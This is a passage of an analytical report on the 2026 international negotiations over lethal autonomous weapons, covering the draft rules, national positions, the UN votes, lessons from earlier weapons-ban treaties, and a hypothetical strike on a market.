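The ICRC answered that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. This is probably the most useful idea in the debate about control. A ship's automatic gun can meet this requirement without anyone approving each shot, if the crew knows what the gun can hit. A munition that might fly on to a market would not meet it, even if an operator had a button to press.

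States still disagree about how much of the list is compulsory. The ICRC regards the measures as a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. Canada said that the measures were not existing obligations and that states did not have to apply all of them together. Two states could therefore endorse the same list, yet one might limit both how long and where a weapon operates while the other limits only how long.

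The December draft prohibited using a weapon if, in the circumstances, its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). To comply, a state would have to learn how the weapon behaves in the conditions the state expects to face, and keep the weapon out of conditions the state doesn't understand. The ICRC wanted to keep both this rule and one in the July draft that required the weapon's targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. The July rule also covered traceability and explainability.

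Some delegations didn't accept predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability as established legal terms. A United Nations transcript shows that on 3 September the chair tried to keep them in the text by clarifying what they meant. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted version doesn't mention any of the four, or design and development. A state that wants to comply with the remaining prohibition has no agreed way to tell whether it knows enough about its weapon.

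The chair also removed a paragraph based on the December draft's rule against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that an army couldn't use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

The accountability provisions in the December draft were firmer, at least in their wording. States "must" ensure that individuals are accountable, through a human chain of command. They must also act to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, and have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated humanitarian law. To help prevent such incidents, they should give operators understandable controls and proper training.

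Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong, because a commander can be held accountable for launching a munition that nobody could later control. But it is easier to hold an officer accountable for the strike itself if they had some control over the weapon.

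The September report left much of this unfinished. A few days later, France told a preparatory meeting that the experts still had to work on how to put accountability into practice, what tests should involve, how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters, and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, unofficial transcript). The United States agreed that the question of modified weapons needed more time. Two armies could therefore endorse the whole text and still disagree about whether a software update requires a review.

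Just before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the word "must" in the text referred only to obligations each state already had, as the United Nations transcript of that session shows. On this reading, a state that has no duty to review new weapons doesn't acquire one by accepting the text.

### The argument that existing law is enough

The United States argues that humanitarian law already requires human judgment in distinguishing civilians from combatants, weighing expected harm and taking precautions. According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates also say that no single standard of control suits every weapon. A system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition over a city. The delegates fear that fixed standards would hamper armies that follow them against enemies that do not. In March 2026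 the delegation rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

Russia agrees that existing law is enough. It told the preparatory meeting that it had heard no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of control.

These are good arguments against a rule that, say, no weapon may search for more than ten minutes, but weaker ones against a rule that an army must test a weapon's limits before relying on them. The Pentagon's directive already requires such testing, so the rule can't be inherently unworkable. American delegates could reply that a president can rewrite a directive in three months, whereas a treaty is much harder to change in the middle of a war.

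The more serious difficulty is cheating. A treaty could restrain the enemies that worry the United States only if they complied, and an inspector can't tell from a munition's casing how its software chooses targets. The treaty could therefore end up restraining only the armies that obey it. This is a reason to prefer rules that outsiders can check, rather than to have no rules.

China's position is between those of these two and the supporters of a treaty. At the preparatory meeting, it supported developing rules within the CCW under a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, meaning those that are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed what their users expected. Under this proposal, armies could use other autonomous weapons if they complied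 with humanitarian law.

The best argument for China's approach is that it condemns the most dangerous machines without threatening the air defences that major powers already own, so those powers might accept it. But hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features it requires. The munition in the test case doesn't qualify, because its operators could still call it off at the time of launch. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* likewise concludes that China's commitment to human control leaves ample room for interpretation.

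### The Red Cross case for two bans

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from existing law, since an army can't direct an attack at a military objective if it doesn't know what its weapon will attack. A treaty ban could still help, because existing law leaves each army to judge its own evidence, and an army that runs fewer tests will discover fewer signs that its weapon is unpredictable. A treaty could specify what evidence is needed, and could apply while engineers are still developing the weapon.

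The second ban would go further than existing law, which lets armies attack enemy soldiers. Under the ICRC's proposed wording, states could not develop or use autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of breaking the law. A sensor looking for a human shape could easily miss that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also worries that police forces would adopt the weapons, and that armed groups or criminals would obtain them.

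Opponents can reply that some places contain only attackers. For example, a machine guarding a closed strip between two armies might make fewer mistakes than a frightened young soldier. The ICRC's claim is about realistic combat in general, so one unusual border doesn't refute it, but a complete ban would prohibit the machine there too. The ban would also not protect soldiers inside a tank, because the tank would remain a permitted target.

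A ban on targeting people is fairly clear because reviewers can check whether a weapon's target descriptions include people, whereas states have argued for a decade about what counts as enough human control. The ICRC would also restrict the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because these are much less likely than other targets to turn out to be protected civilian objects by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but the July draft didn't.

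### The vote in October and the conference in November

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the ICRC counts it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly passed an earlier resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The General Assembly decides by vote and no state has a veto, but these resolutions don't oblige anyone to negotiate.

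The 163 may include states that don't want a binding treaty, since "an instrument" could also be a political declaration. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 in September. Seventy is about 55% of the 128 members, which would be enough to start negotiations if the CCW decided by majority vote.

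Before the Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, relaying a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) said that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Negotiators finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, having spent hours of the night on a few words.

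They gave the group of experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it should recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity.

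The new mandate is a modest advance because it requires the experts to develop an instrument, whereas the previous one required them only to formulate its elements. But the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion wouldn't settle the outstanding disagreements, and Panama had suggested that five days of meetings would be enough if the group was only going to repeat itself. The United States wanted several years and more sessions, partly to examine technical questions in detail. Outsiders may find it hard to judge how well the group uses the time. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots criticised the exclusion of civil society and observers from many of the November discussions.

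### Treaties made without the major powers

Supporters of weapons bans have negotiated outside the CCW before. In 1996 its members tightened their rules on mines but couldn't agree to prohibit anti-personnel ones. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they adopted the Mine Ban Treaty the following year. The conference could decide by vote, so the United States couldn't insist on an exception for Korea, and it never signed the treaty. Norway started a similar process after CCW members failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate on cluster munitions, which led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008.

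The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have achieved a good deal, even though Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States have stayed out of both. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by the end of 2023. The open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. The United States hardly used them in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, even though no treaty it had joined banned them. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, though not only because of the treaty, since some wars ended and donors paid for clearance.

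Part of this progress has since been reversed. Russia has used both kinds of weapon extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024, the year recorded casualties passed 6,000. A treaty without the major powers can also lose members when one of those powers threatens them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

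Neither treaty has an inspectorate. Governments report each year on their stockpiles and on clearance, and other members question those that miss deadlines. Members of the mine treaty can send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator but apparently never have. Landmine Monitor, a research project run by campaigners, does much of the checking. Outside scrutiny can lead a government to admit a violation, as Yemen's did in 2013 after journalists and campaigners had reported on mines laid near its capital in 2011.

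Autonomous weapons would be harder to monitor than landmines. Observers can count mines in a depot and watch engineers blow them up, but a state could claim to have removed a munition's autonomous mode and later restore it with a software update. Investigators can also recognise a mine from its fragments, whereas years after the fighting in Libya, no outside investigator has established whether a Kargu-2 chose a target there by itself. Armies also had less to lose from a ban on mines in the 1990s, when many officers thought mines were of limited use.

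Some supporters of a treaty might not leave the CCW to negotiate one elsewhere. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them, because rival processes could deepen divisions. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW therefore looks more like a fallback if the experts fail in 2028 than a first choice. It could still bind many countries that buy these weapons or make parts for them, and the prospect of it may encourage the major powers to offer more within the CCW.

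The mine treaty also requires members to impose criminal penalties for prohibited acts such as using a mine, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the accused meant to kill civilians. A treaty on autonomous weapons could usefully copy this by making it an offence to launch one without a tested shut-off. That would avoid much of the difficulty of proving mens rea, at least for strikes after the law changed.

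### The market under the draft text

Suppose the army in the test case belonged to a state that had accepted the whole December draft, including the provisions that were later removed.

| Provision | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|
| Don't use a weapon whose effects you can't anticipate and limit | The best argument against the army, since nobody knew what the munition would do under jamming |
| Limit time and area | The commander set 30 minutes and a 10 km square, so the army complied when it gave the order |
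| Make sure people can deactivate the weapon, and/or that it can disable itself | The army could claim to comply because operators had a working link at launch |
| Test the weapon, including with realistic simulations | The army fell short, but the draft uses only "should" |
| Investigate incidents that may have broken humanitarian law | The army must hold an internal inquiry, but needn't publish it |

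On the first provision, the army would point to its 300 clean engagements. It might borrow Singapore's argument that legality depends on what people could anticipate and doesn't require perfect prediction. The families' government could reply that the army had no basis for any prediction about jamming. The government has the better argument, but the rule would be much easier to apply if it required tests against the interference an army expects.

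The words "and/or" are a bigger problem because they let an army rely on a radio link alone, which an enemy will try to cut first. States would probably do more for people like the six at the market by changing "and/or" to "and", and by requiring a shut-off that works without the link, than by agreeing on a definition of human control.

The ICRC's extra provisions might not have prevented the deaths. The ICRC's ban would have kept the munition out of the army's stores if it targeted soldiers. But if it targeted tanks, both provisions would have allowed the launch, and a faulty timer or a market stall mistaken for a tank could have led to the same deaths.

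The December draft would leave many of the families' difficulties unresolved. It has no provision on compensation and doesn't change which courts can hear a claim against a foreign army or what defences a manufacturer has. It repeats that individuals are accountable without creating a crime that covers carelessness. It also doesn't require an army to warn people in the path of a runaway weapon, or to give an outside investigator the launch records. The army would conduct the required inquiry itself, and could avoid it by deciding that a munition with a broken shut-off was an accident and not a possible violation.
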